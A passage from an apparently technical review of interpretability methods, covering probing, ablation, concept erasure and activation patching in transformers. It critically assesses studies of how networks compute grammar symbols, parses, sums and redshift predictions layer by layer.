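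Some networks trained on sentences with trees of every shape, and others only on sentences in which every symbol expands into three. Parley tested both groups on new sentences of the second kind. About 10^16 such sentences exist, so a network could not succeed by memorising them. The test was harder for the first group, because only about one in 8,000 of its training sentences had that tree shape.

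When the tree shape varies, the *inside-outside algorithm* gives the best possible prediction of the missing token. Its inside pass works up from the tokens, and its outside pass works back down to the missing one. During the inside pass, some stretches of text fit a rule by accident. The outside pass uses the rest of the sentence to discard these false matches.

#### When and where the symbols become readable

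Parley probed for three hidden symbols in the 27-token sentences. One generates tokens 22 to 24, another generates tokens 19 to 21, and the third, one level higher, generates tokens 1 to 9. Because these networks are decoders, Parley read each symbol at the last token it generates.

The networks learned in stages. Their test loss plateaued at several levels, which Parley could calculate from how much of the grammar a predictor has learned. Probe results at four checkpoints, from 1,024 to about 2.1 million training steps, matched these stages. The symbol for tokens 22 to 24 became readable first, then the one for tokens 19 to 21, and finally the one for tokens 1 to 9. Each became readable at the stage where further improvement required it. In the fully trained networks with 6 and 12 layers, the highest symbol was readable from around the middle layer onwards.

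Parley then probed the final position for the missing token. Early in training, the score stopped improving after the first few layers. In the fully trained networks, it kept improving through the second half of the layers, after the highest symbol had become readable. The last learning stage, which uses all three levels of rules, needed more layers to reach its best loss than the stage before it.

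Networks trained on a single tree shape divided the computation across layers differently. Three layers, one for each level of the grammar, were enough, and a linear probe after layer k could reach the best possible loss for stage k. Three layers were not enough for varying trees, even with wider states and about ten million training steps. Parley conjectures that four is the minimum. Six layers trained more reliably, and twelve brought almost no further benefit.

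Parley's approximate formula gives best losses of about 1, 0.51 and 0.38 bits for the three stages in this grammar, compared with 3 bits for a guess among eight symbols. If a probe's loss matched these values at layers 1, 2 and 3, 76% of the total improvement would occur at layer 1, 19% at layer 2 and 5% at layer 3, even though each layer had applied one level of rules. As with the sum and the parity, the size of a gain depends on how much each partial result reveals about the target.

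#### Which explanations remain

The early checkpoints serve as a control. They have the same architecture and inputs as the finished network, but a probe cannot read the highest symbol from them, so neither the architecture nor the inputs can explain why the probe later succeeds. The network also could not have reached its final loss using only the last nine tokens.

It could still use that information in some form other than the hidden symbols. The three symbols show their clearest order during training, which does not establish an order across layers. The evidence for the outside pass is also indirect, because the probe at the final position predicts the missing token, not the quantities that the outside pass calculates. Its score would also improve if the final position were gradually collecting finished symbols from elsewhere. A closer test would probe for the probability of each symbol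 above the missing token, given the rest of the sentence. Parley did not intervene on the hidden symbols, so the study cannot show that they affect the prediction.

In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained four-layer encoders on sentences generated from four-level trees of a fixed shape. They checked the networks' probabilities as well as their accuracy, and the probabilities closely matched those of the exact algorithm. They also trained networks on data that lacked some of the correlations in the upper levels of the tree, then tested them on ordinary sentences. Each network was as accurate as the exact algorithm run on the same false assumption that those correlations were missing.

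A network using a crude shortcut would be unlikely to make such specific mistakes. But any accurate method gives the same probabilities, so matching outputs don't show which steps the network used. Garnier-Brun and colleagues therefore used attention maps and probes, which indicated that successive layers reconstructed successive levels of the tree.

Predictions about position can be just as useful. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) studied a GPT-2-style network on a grammar with five levels, in which every symbol expands into two. At the first token of a pair, such a network cannot determine which symbol generated the pair, because it has not yet seen the second token. After layer 1, the second position of each pair encoded that parent symbol, and this pattern repeated along the whole sentence. At the next level, the pattern repeated every four tokens. Neither uniform mixing nor a cue that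 affects neighbouring tokens equally, such as topic, would produce this alternating pattern. But the pattern does not show whether the network computes the symbols for larger blocks from the symbols for pairs or directly from the tokens.

### Phrases before clauses in BERT

For natural language, researchers don't know the algorithm, but they can compare the orders in which a parser might work. *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida et al., 2025) considers a bottom-up parser, which completes the phrases and then attaches them to the main verb, a top-down parser, which starts with the main verb's links, and a parallel parser, which does both at once. In "The concert caused a major stir", the main verb's links connect "caused" to "concert" and "stir", while the link from "the" to "concert" is inside a phrase.

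Their probe learns a linear map that makes the distance between two word vectors approximate the number of links between those words in the parse tree. An algorithm then connects the words into the tree with the shortest total length, and the score is the share of true links that this tree contains. Someya and colleagues fitted cumulative probes of this kind and calculated the expected layer, as Tenney and colleagues had done, but separately for each phrase and for the clause.

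Someya and colleagues sorted their 50,000 single-clause sentences into four groups by structure. In BERT-base and BERT-large, the links of the clause had the highest expected layer in every group. In two sizes of GPT-2, the clause and the phrases had similar expected layers, which they interpret as a sign that the models build both in parallel.

The BERT results are evidence against a top-down order, and they give more detail than a single curve for the whole parse. They do not show that BERT builds clauses from finished phrases, because link length could also explain the order. Links inside phrases often join neighbouring words, while links to the verb tend to be longer. If longer links take more layers to detect, the same order would appear even if BERT found every link independently. Comparing links of the same length would test this.

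The scoring may also contribute to the order. Because the algorithm chooses a whole tree, a false link from a word inside a phrase can replace a true link to the verb. Errors within phrases could then keep the clause's score low until later layers, even if the verb's links were already clear. The contrast with GPT-2 is hard to interpret because its vector for the subject cannot reflect a verb that has not yet appeared. Someya and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot follow how such a model builds a parse word by word.

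They also looked for a connection with behaviour, using 1,000 sentence pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base scored the correct version higher in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983. In the pairs they got wrong, the clause's links tended to appear earlier than usual in BERT-base but later than usual in BERT-large.

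Someya and colleagues suggest that building the clause too early or too late causes errors. Their result is weak evidence that the later computation depends on the earlier parse, because it rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and because almost any difference in timing could fit their explanation.

### Carries, sums and digits

The well-known algorithm for addition starts with the ones column and carries to the next. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, probed the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solved 97% of problems with up to six digits. All the probes read the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer.

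| What the probe or logit lens looks for | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Whether the problem has the form a + b, b + a or a + a | Nearly 100% by layer 14, for four-digit numbers |
| A carry from the ones, tens or hundreds | Rises from about layer 14, nearly 100% by layer 19 |
| The sum, out of ten consecutive values | Rises from layer 8, sharply at about layer 16, nearly 100% by layer 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | High and stable after about layer 28 |
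| The answer as the model's top choice | First appears between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30 |

Yan divides the process into four stages: the structure of the problem, the core calculation, the digits of the result and the output. Yan considers this order consistent with a model that computes sums rather than recalls patterns.

The order fits the school algorithm poorly, since that algorithm would find the ones digit before the first carry and the last digit before the whole sum. Here the probe scores for the carries and the sum reached nearly 100% at about the same layer, and those for the separate digits did so roughly nine layers later. The only hint of carrying from column to column is that the probe for the ones carry peaked at about layer 18, the one for the tens at 19 and the one for the hundreds at 19 or 20, but differences of one layer are weak evidence.

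The probe for the sum may have succeeded at an earlier layer than the probes for its digits because the datasets differed. To probe for the sum, Yan used ranges such as 500 to 509, with 400 examples of each value. All the sums in such a range have the same hundreds and tens digits, so the probe only had to identify the ones digit, which it did almost perfectly at layer 19. The separate probe for the ones digit used just 1,000 problems, whose sums could be any three-digit number, and reached high accuracy at a much later layer. Its smaller and more varied dataset could have delayed its success even if the model had finished the calculation by layer 19. Training both probes on the same problems would show whether the third stage is real.

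The choice of token position also matters. Yan's curve for the sum rises sharply at about layer 16, almost the same depth as the two transfer layers that Mamidanna and colleagues found in the closely related Llama-3-8B. The rise may therefore show when the numbers reach the last token, with the calculation following quickly.

Yan's results make it unlikely that the answer appears in the final layers without any earlier sign of the sum. However, the model could still be recognising many separate patterns. The two numbers determine every carry, so a pattern for a certain range of digits could let a probe read a carry even if the model doesn't pass it to the next column. Yan acknowledges that the probes do not show that the model uses these features or follows a carrying procedure.

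*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) added a control for position. The model had to continue a number sequence, a task that combines the first difference with the final number. A linear probe read the first difference accurately at the 27th token, but its R² for the difference was negative at the 57th token, where the final number was readable. This rules out the possibility that a probe could read the difference from any token with general information about the numbers. The study then tested the proposed steps by intervention.

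### Learning a regression from examples

The approach predates these studies. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, trained transformers on lists of up to 40 examples. Each example paired an input vector x with a number y = w·x, and the weights w differed from list to list. The network had to predict y for a new x, so it had to infer the weights from the examples. Its predictions closely matched those of ordinary least squares, which calculates

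w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs so far and y holds their values.

This formula has an obvious intermediate result, the *moment vector* Xᵀy. Akyürek and colleagues probed for both the moment vector and the weights in a network trained on four-dimensional inputs. Their probe took a learned weighted average of the states across positions and passed it to a linear or a small nonlinear network. The moment vector became readable at around layer 7 and the weights at around layer 12, in the expected order. The nonlinear probe did better on both, which they took as a sign that the network does not store them linearly.

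Akyürek and colleagues used a different *control task* from Hewitt and Liang's random labels. They trained a second network on lists in which every weight was always 1, so it had no weights to infer. They then gave it lists with varying weights and fitted the same probes. The errors were much higher, so a capable probe would not have done as well on just any trained transformer. The original result depends on the network having learned to infer weights from examples. This is a stricter comparison than a randomly initialized network, because the control network has also learned to predict y from x.

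The order of the two results does not identify the algorithm. Gradient descent also fits the weights, by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error. If all the weights start at zero, its first step over all the examples makes them proportional to the moment vector Xᵀy, so that vector comes first in both algorithms.

The two targets are also strongly correlated. The inputs in this study are independent normal variables with variance 1, so XᵀX is close to n times the identity matrix after many examples, and the moment vector is close to n times the weights. For n examples in d dimensions, with n at least d, the best linear prediction of a weight from the matching entry of the moment vector has

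R² = n / (n + d + 1)

With 40 examples and four dimensions, the formula gives 0.89. A probe for the moment vector could therefore score well even if the network had found the weights without calculating that vector. We could also mistake a rough estimate of the weights at an earlier layer for the moment vector. The two targets are easier to tell apart in lists with only a few examples, since the formula gives 0.50 with five examples.

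## Whether later layers use what earlier layers encode

To find out whether later layers use an encoded value, a researcher has to change it inside the network and measure what happens downstream.

### Ablation, erasure and patching

*Ablation* removes the output of a component, such as an attention head. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs, which carries no information about the current input. If the model then does worse, it depended on something in that output, though not necessarily on the property that a probe can read there.

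*Erasure* removes a property from the state without changing the components. Subtracting only a probe's direction, as Sanghavi did, may leave enough information for a new probe to predict the property. Suppose the state is h = (y, y + e), where the target y and the noise e are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear probe for y uses only the first number. Removing its direction leaves (0, y + e), from which a new probe can still predict y with an R² of 0.5.

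*Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE) avoids this problem. It replaces h with

h′ = h − σ · σᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the states, and σ lists the covariance of each number in the state with y. In the example, σ is (1, 1) and Σ⁻¹σ is (1, 0), so h′ is (0, e) and y is gone. In general, LEACE guarantees only that no linear probe can predict y. A nonlinear probe may still succeed, and so may a later layer.

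*Activation patching* replaces a state with the state from another run, the *donor*. Patching a whole state tests everything it encodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a narrower version that works only within the subspace a probe reads. If P projects onto that subspace, the patched state is

h′ = h − Ph + Ph(donor)

### The decisive test

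The definition of stepwise construction requires that a changed intermediate result should change the next one in the way the algorithm predicts. A researcher can test this in four steps:

1. Find a layer and position where a probe reads the intermediate result q, and choose a donor input whose result is q′.
2. Replace only the part of the state that encodes q, and let the remaining layers run.
3. Read the next intermediate result with a probe fitted on unmodified runs. It should equal f(q′, x), where x still comes from the original input.
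4. Check that the model's output is the one the algorithm gives for q′.

The donor's own answer should differ from the answer the patch is expected to produce. In the earlier arithmetic task (digit D of N in base B), changing B^D from 16 to 10 for N = 255 should change the answer from 15 to 9. A donor with N = 378, B = 10 and D = 1 supplies the value 10, but its own answer is 7. If the patched network answers 7, the patch carried over more than B^D.

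The test also needs controls that disturb the state by the same amount, because any large disturbance can damage the output. Removing the same number of random directions may be too weak a control, because in a state of 768 numbers a random direction carries on average 1/768 of the variance, while a direction found by a probe may carry much more. A stricter control moves the state equally far in a random direction. Another control uses a donor with the same q but different inputs, which should leave the next result unchanged.

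Darade and Thorat ran a test of this kind on the arithmetic task. They trained three ten-layer transformers, which answered 99.83% of held-out problems correctly on average. Linear probes at the position of the digit D read B^D with an R² of 1.00 after the first layer and N/B^D with an R² of 0.96 after the third. The answer was most readable at an output position after the ninth or tenth layer, with an R² of 0.94. A regression directly on N, B and D reached at most 0.50 for any of these targets. These scores therefore fit the proposed steps, although untrained networks already encoded much of the quotient.

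The output positions can get information from D's position only through attention. Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read there, at every layer, with the corresponding vectors from a donor. When the donor differed only in N or only in B, the models gave the original answer every time. When it differed only in D, they gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The quotient depends on all three numbers, so if the models had taken it from this position, changes in N and B would also have affected their answers.

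This patch replaced everything that the output positions read from D's position, so the negative result is stronger evidence than one from a patch along a single probe's direction. It counts against any value there that depends on N or B, however the network stores it. But the model could still calculate in steps at the output positions, where N, B and D arrive by mostly separate routes. Darade and Thorat did not break down that part of the computation.

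### Where image information enters AION-1

Zhang and colleagues used ablation, erasure and patching alongside layer-wise probes to study the astronomy model AION-1. The task was to predict a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light that astronomers use to estimate its distance. One input had nine tokens of *photometry*, eight for the galaxy's brightness and one for dust in the Milky Way. The other added 576 tokens for an image of the galaxy. Small networks trained on the encoder's final states predicted redshift with an R² of 0.869 from photometry alone and 0.931 with the image.

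With images, the linear probe score for redshift rose from 0.72 at the token embedding to 0.82 after the first of the twelve blocks and 0.92 at the end. No later block added more than 0.03. Without images, the score also rose, from about 0.75 after block 1 to 0.83 at the end. The gap between the two scores, which measures what the image adds, grew from 0.02 to 0.07 in block 1 and by only 0.02 over the next eleven blocks. Most of the rise after block 1 therefore does not come from the image, although the scores with images alone make it look as if the model gradually builds redshift from the image.

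Zhang and colleagues checked this by patching. They paired each galaxy's photometry with another galaxy's image, which lowered R² to −0.13. They then swapped one block's update (its output minus its input) between the runs with the right and wrong images, and let all later blocks run normally. The table shows their results for four of the blocks, converted to R².

| Block whose update they exchanged | Right update in the wrong-image run | Wrong update in the right-image run |
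|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.91 |

Only block 1 was both sufficient to restore the full score and necessary to keep it, but the later blocks still contribute. Images add 0.061 to the score. The wrong update in block 2 alone removed 0.039, or 62% of that gain, and the wrong update in any one of blocks 3 to 12 removed between 12% and 42% of it. These losses look small in the table because a wrong image lowers the score far more than no image does.

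Block 1's update is "sufficient" only in the sense that patching in the right update gives blocks 2 to 12 nearly the right state, which they then process as usual. The result shows that nearly all the image information the model uses passes through this update, but not that block 1 finishes computing the redshift. The result would be the same if the update were simply much larger than the embeddings it is added to. Patching here locates where the image information enters, but the steps that turn it into a redshift remain unknown.

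### The head with the best probe score

Zhang and colleagues looked for the responsible attention heads in block 1. One candidate property was *spatial extent*, measured by how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small central aperture. Head 1 encoded it best of the twelve heads, with a probe R² of 0.767, compared with 0.643 for the next head. The main direction in Head 1's output also tracked distance from the centre of the image, as one would expect from a head that measures size.

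But zeroing Head 1 changed the redshift R² by less than 0.002 in every quintile of galaxy extent. Zeros are an unusual input for later layers, so Zhang and colleagues also patched in Head 1's output from galaxies with the same redshift but very different extent. If the prediction depended entirely on this head, it should have moved all the way to the donor galaxy's prediction, giving a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.008 and 0.003 in the two directions.

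The model does use spatial extent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each image with a compact blob of the same brightness, R² fell to 0.556, well below the score without images. The damage was greater for galaxies whose true size was larger, with R² at 0.671 for the most compact fifth and 0.309 for the most extended. Blurring the images hurt compact galaxies most, and a general disturbance would not produce these opposite trends.

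Removing Head 1 had little effect because other heads also encode spatial extent. A probe on the remaining eleven heads scored 0.771, about the same as a probe on Head 1 alone, and a probe on all twelve scored 0.891. The head with the best probe score was therefore not one the model needed.

Erasure gave a similar result. LEACE lowered the probe score for spatial extent after block 1 from 0.903 to 0, but the score was back at 0.909 right after block 2's attention sub-layer, compared with 0.912 without erasure. This may be because Zhang and colleagues fitted the eraser to the average over all positions. Individual positions could still encode extent, and attention in block 2 could weight them unequally. Nonlinear traces could also have survived. A large gain like this does not require the layer to work out the property from the original image.

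The erasure also lowered the final probe score for redshift from 0.918 to 0.865, while an eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it only to 0.908. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses spatial extent. But the erased direction also held information about redshift, since the redshift probe's score fell by 0.105 immediately after the erasure. Losing that information may explain some of the final drop, and the shuffled-label control does not rule this out, so the changed images are better evidence.

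### The head with the largest effect

Dust in a galaxy dims and reddens its light, which makes its redshift harder to predict from photometry. Linear probes predicted the amount of dust only weakly, with an R² of 0.45 after block 1 and 0.59 at the end of the model. Within block 1, head 3 encoded dust best, but a linear probe on that head reached an R² of only 0.264, and a nonlinear probe reached 0.397.

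Zeroing Head 3 lowered the redshift R² by 0.052, while zeroing any other head in the block lowered it by at most 0.003. In the dustiest fifth of galaxies, zeroing Head 3 lowered R² from 0.863 to 0.754, slightly below the 0.774 from photometry alone. When Zhang and colleagues instead mean-ablated the other eleven heads, R² stayed at 0.928. So among the heads of block 1, Head 3 is necessary for most of the benefit of images and sufficient for nearly all of it.

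The size of the effect depends on the type of ablation. Replacing Head 3's output with its mean worsened performance by 0.099, almost twice as much as zeroing it and more than the whole benefit of images. An ablation effect therefore does not directly measure the share of the benefit that a head supplies. Part of the effect may come from how later layers respond to a misleading input.

It is also unclear what Head 3 computes. Its output closed only 5% of the gap between redshift probes with and without images, so a probe can't read most of the extra redshift information directly from that output. Zhang and colleagues tested several operations that astronomers would expect, such as correcting for dust in the Milky Way, and found support for none. They also looked for later heads that pass on Head 3's effect, but freezing the four strongest candidates at their normal outputs removed only 3%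 of the effect of ablating Head 3 in the dustiest galaxies.

AION-1 is therefore evidence, in both directions, against using probe scores to locate a computation. It is not evidence for a chain of intermediate results, because none of the experiments involved changing one result and correctly predicting the value of the next.

### Removing a property layer by layer

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. Their method trains a linear classifier for a property, projects BERT's hidden states onto the directions the classifier does not use, and repeats this until a new classifier does little better than always predicting the most common label.

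"Amnesic Probing" first tested the effect of erasing properties from the final states of BERT-base. A linear probe identified the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, but erasing this property did not reduce the model's accuracy in predicting words. Erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun or verb, reduced that accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in word-prediction accuracy after erasure (about 0.09), though six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well.

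They then erased a property after one layer and fitted new probes to the later layers. When BERT could see every word, later layers largely recovered coarse parts of speech erased in the first seven layers, with probe accuracy 5.7 to 12.7 points below normal. After erasure in the upper layers, accuracy was 16.6 to 46.4 points below normal. When BERT instead had to fill in a masked word, erasing the property after layer 2 kept probe accuracy at the masked position between 32.7% and 42.1% in all later layers, close to the 31.8% from always choosing the most common label.

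The effect of erasure on word prediction did not follow the probe curves across layers. With all words visible, erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, lowering word-prediction accuracy by 41.0 points more than the random control did, although Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech in the early layers. With masked words, the damage was greatest around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes predicted parts of speech accurately only towards the top layers.

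Given the recovery results, damage may peak late because fewer layers remain to restore the erased property, even if the network uses it throughout. Nine layers remain after an erasure at layer 3, but only one after an erasure at layer 11. This is a reason for caution about Elazar and colleagues' claim that their approach reveals which layers are responsible for processing a property. The shrinking chance of recovery cannot explain the early peak for masked words, which is better evidence that the early layers matter there.

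The erasure method can also exaggerate the damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with all words visible. The repeated-classifier method applied 779 projections to remove grammatical relations from vectors of only 768 numbers. LEACE and *mean projection*, which uses the differences between class averages, needed 41. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after each erasure and, in brackets, after the same number of random projections. Accuracy without erasure was 94.1%.

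| Method | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With repeated classifiers, random projections caused larger losses than the targeted ones in two of the three cases, so the losses in those cases can't be attributed to removing the property. The more precise methods still showed an effect in every case, but a much smaller one. For grammatical relations, the loss fell from 85 points to 15 or 7. Elazar and colleagues used repeated classifiers for their layer-by-layer results, so the sizes of those effects are uncertain too, although they limited the recovery experiments to properties that needed fewer projections.

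### How much later layers build on earlier ones

Another approach is to ask how much layers depend on each other at all, without choosing a property. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in the language model Llama 3.1 70B as it processed ten mathematical word problems. For each later layer, they measured

‖u − u′‖ / ‖u‖

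where u is the layer's normal update and u′ is its update after the skip. They took the largest value over all tokens and problems, so that rare dependencies would count.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed later layers' updates, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. The second half still affected the model's next-word prediction. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones, layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. They conclude that the later layers mostly refine the prediction for the current token and do not compute partial results for reuse.

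They also looked for signs that harder problems use more layers. After a given layer, they replaced one token's state with an average state and measured how much the answer changed. If a model works through a sum in steps, the numbers used in later steps should stay important for more layers. In their arithmetic example, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and the later numbers did not stay important for longer than the earlier ones.

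This result does not rule out stepwise calculation at the last token. Mamidanna and colleagues found that a closely related model can transfer all the numbers to the last token in two layers near the middle. The original tokens would then stop affecting the output at the same depth, whether or not the model went on to calculate in steps. The weak dependence between layers in the second half is stronger evidence against a long chain of steps there.

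For a more systematic test, Csordás and colleagues computed a *depth score*, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score did not increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts that a question combined. However, they used only 20 examples per level, and an average over all layers can hide a small shift. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens and patching on questions about family relationships and found "some limited evidence" that pretrained models adapt their depth.

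The pattern seems to come from training as well as architecture. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics, later steps did use deeper layers. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model mostly did not have this effect. A rising probe curve in the second half of a large language model is therefore doubtful evidence that the model builds the feature step by step, but the same curve in a small model trained on one task may need a different interpretation.

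### Readable early, effective late

A property can also be easiest to decode at layers where changing it has little effect. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a language model infers its conversation partner's expertise, using synthetic dialogues in which models played research partners at four levels of expertise. Probe accuracy for the level was highest in the early layers and fell to near chance before the middle of the network.

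The study then injected the difference between two levels of expertise at various layers and measured the change in a fixed readout from a late layer. The injection had hardly any effect at the layer where the probe did best, but almost all of it reached the late layer when it was made past the midpoint, more than ten times as much. A random control matched for content and a diagnostic without a probe supported the location of this transition.

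The result indicates that the peak of the probe curve is a poor place to intervene, but the effect was measured in a late-layer readout, not in the model's reply. To show that the model acts on its partner's expertise, an intervention would have to change what the model writes. A difference injected near the readout also passes through fewer layers that could rotate or shrink it, and the measurements in Sanghavi's patching experiment have the same problem. The study used one model and is presented as an initial demonstration.

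A patch can also fail because it comes too late. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) patched selected states between pairs of almost identical prompts in Llama models. Patches before a certain layer often changed the answer, while later ones largely failed. If a model has already copied the instruction to another position, a later patch at the original position does not change that copy. A failed patch may therefore mean that the network has already used the value, has not yet used it, or never uses it. Telling these cases apart requires patching across layers and positions.

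### Tracing the origin of a probe score

Interventions can also show what produces the probe score itself. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced the scores of probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-2B. They replaced the model's feed-forward sub-layers with *transcoders*, networks that approximate a sub-layer's output as a sum of a few features that are easier to interpret. They could then follow each feature's contribution forward through a graph of connected features to the probe score w·h.

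For toxicity, the mean score on toxic prompts rose most steeply at layer 22 of 26, but features in the first layer already predicted much of the score. One responded to insults about a person's intelligence and another to slurs and strong swear words. The score therefore rose most steeply many layers after the network had detected the main cues. In a representative prompt for each concept, the features in the graph changed rapidly over the early layers. From around layers 8 to 12 onwards, the features in adjacent layers overlapped by about 90%.

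The tracing also showed that the probes had learned unintended cues. The feature most useful for predicting the sentiment score appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and responded almost equally to positive and negative ones. It apparently detected that the text was a film review, which an accuracy curve would not have shown.

Palit and colleagues then removed features that appeared only in the graph for the probe score or only in the graph for the next token. For toxicity, removing the probe-only features lowered the score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the token-only features left the score at 101.8 and changed the token every time. They conclude that the model represents concepts and generates tokens through separate mechanisms.

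The way they chose the features favours this result. A feature enters the probe-only group because tracing showed that it made no important contribution to the next token, so removing it is expected to leave that token unchanged. Checking only the next token is also a narrow test, since a model could use toxicity several words later. The separation was less clear for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features changed the next token in 25% of prompts in Gemma-2-2B, and left the probe score unchanged in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The experiments support the narrower claim that many features can raise a probe score without affecting the model's next token.

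### Redundancy, compensation and unnatural states

A network may use a property even if an intervention on that property has no effect. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the residual stream when a sentence is plural, and a later unit responds whenever the total exceeds 0.5. Removing either head leaves a total of 1, so the unit still responds, but removing both stops the response. AION-1 has this kind of redundancy for spatial extent, so tests on single heads would have missed that the model uses it.

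Later layers can also compensate for damage. They may restore an erased property from what remains, or other components may change their outputs and make up for the missing one. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this happened often. One way to check is to remove the earlier component while holding the later ones at their normal outputs. If the direct effect is then much larger than the effect when the later components can respond, they were compensating.

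A successful intervention can also mislead, because it may put the network in a state that it never produces on its own. Zeroing a head can push the residual stream outside its usual range. Even a patch from a real input can create an impossible combination, as when AION-1 received one galaxy's photometry with another's image. The network may then respond through a pathway it does not normally use. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing donor inputs that differ from the original only in the tested value, and by keeping that value within its normal range. If the next result follows the algorithm's formula across many such values, an accidental response is much less likely, because random damage rarely produces the results the formula predicts.
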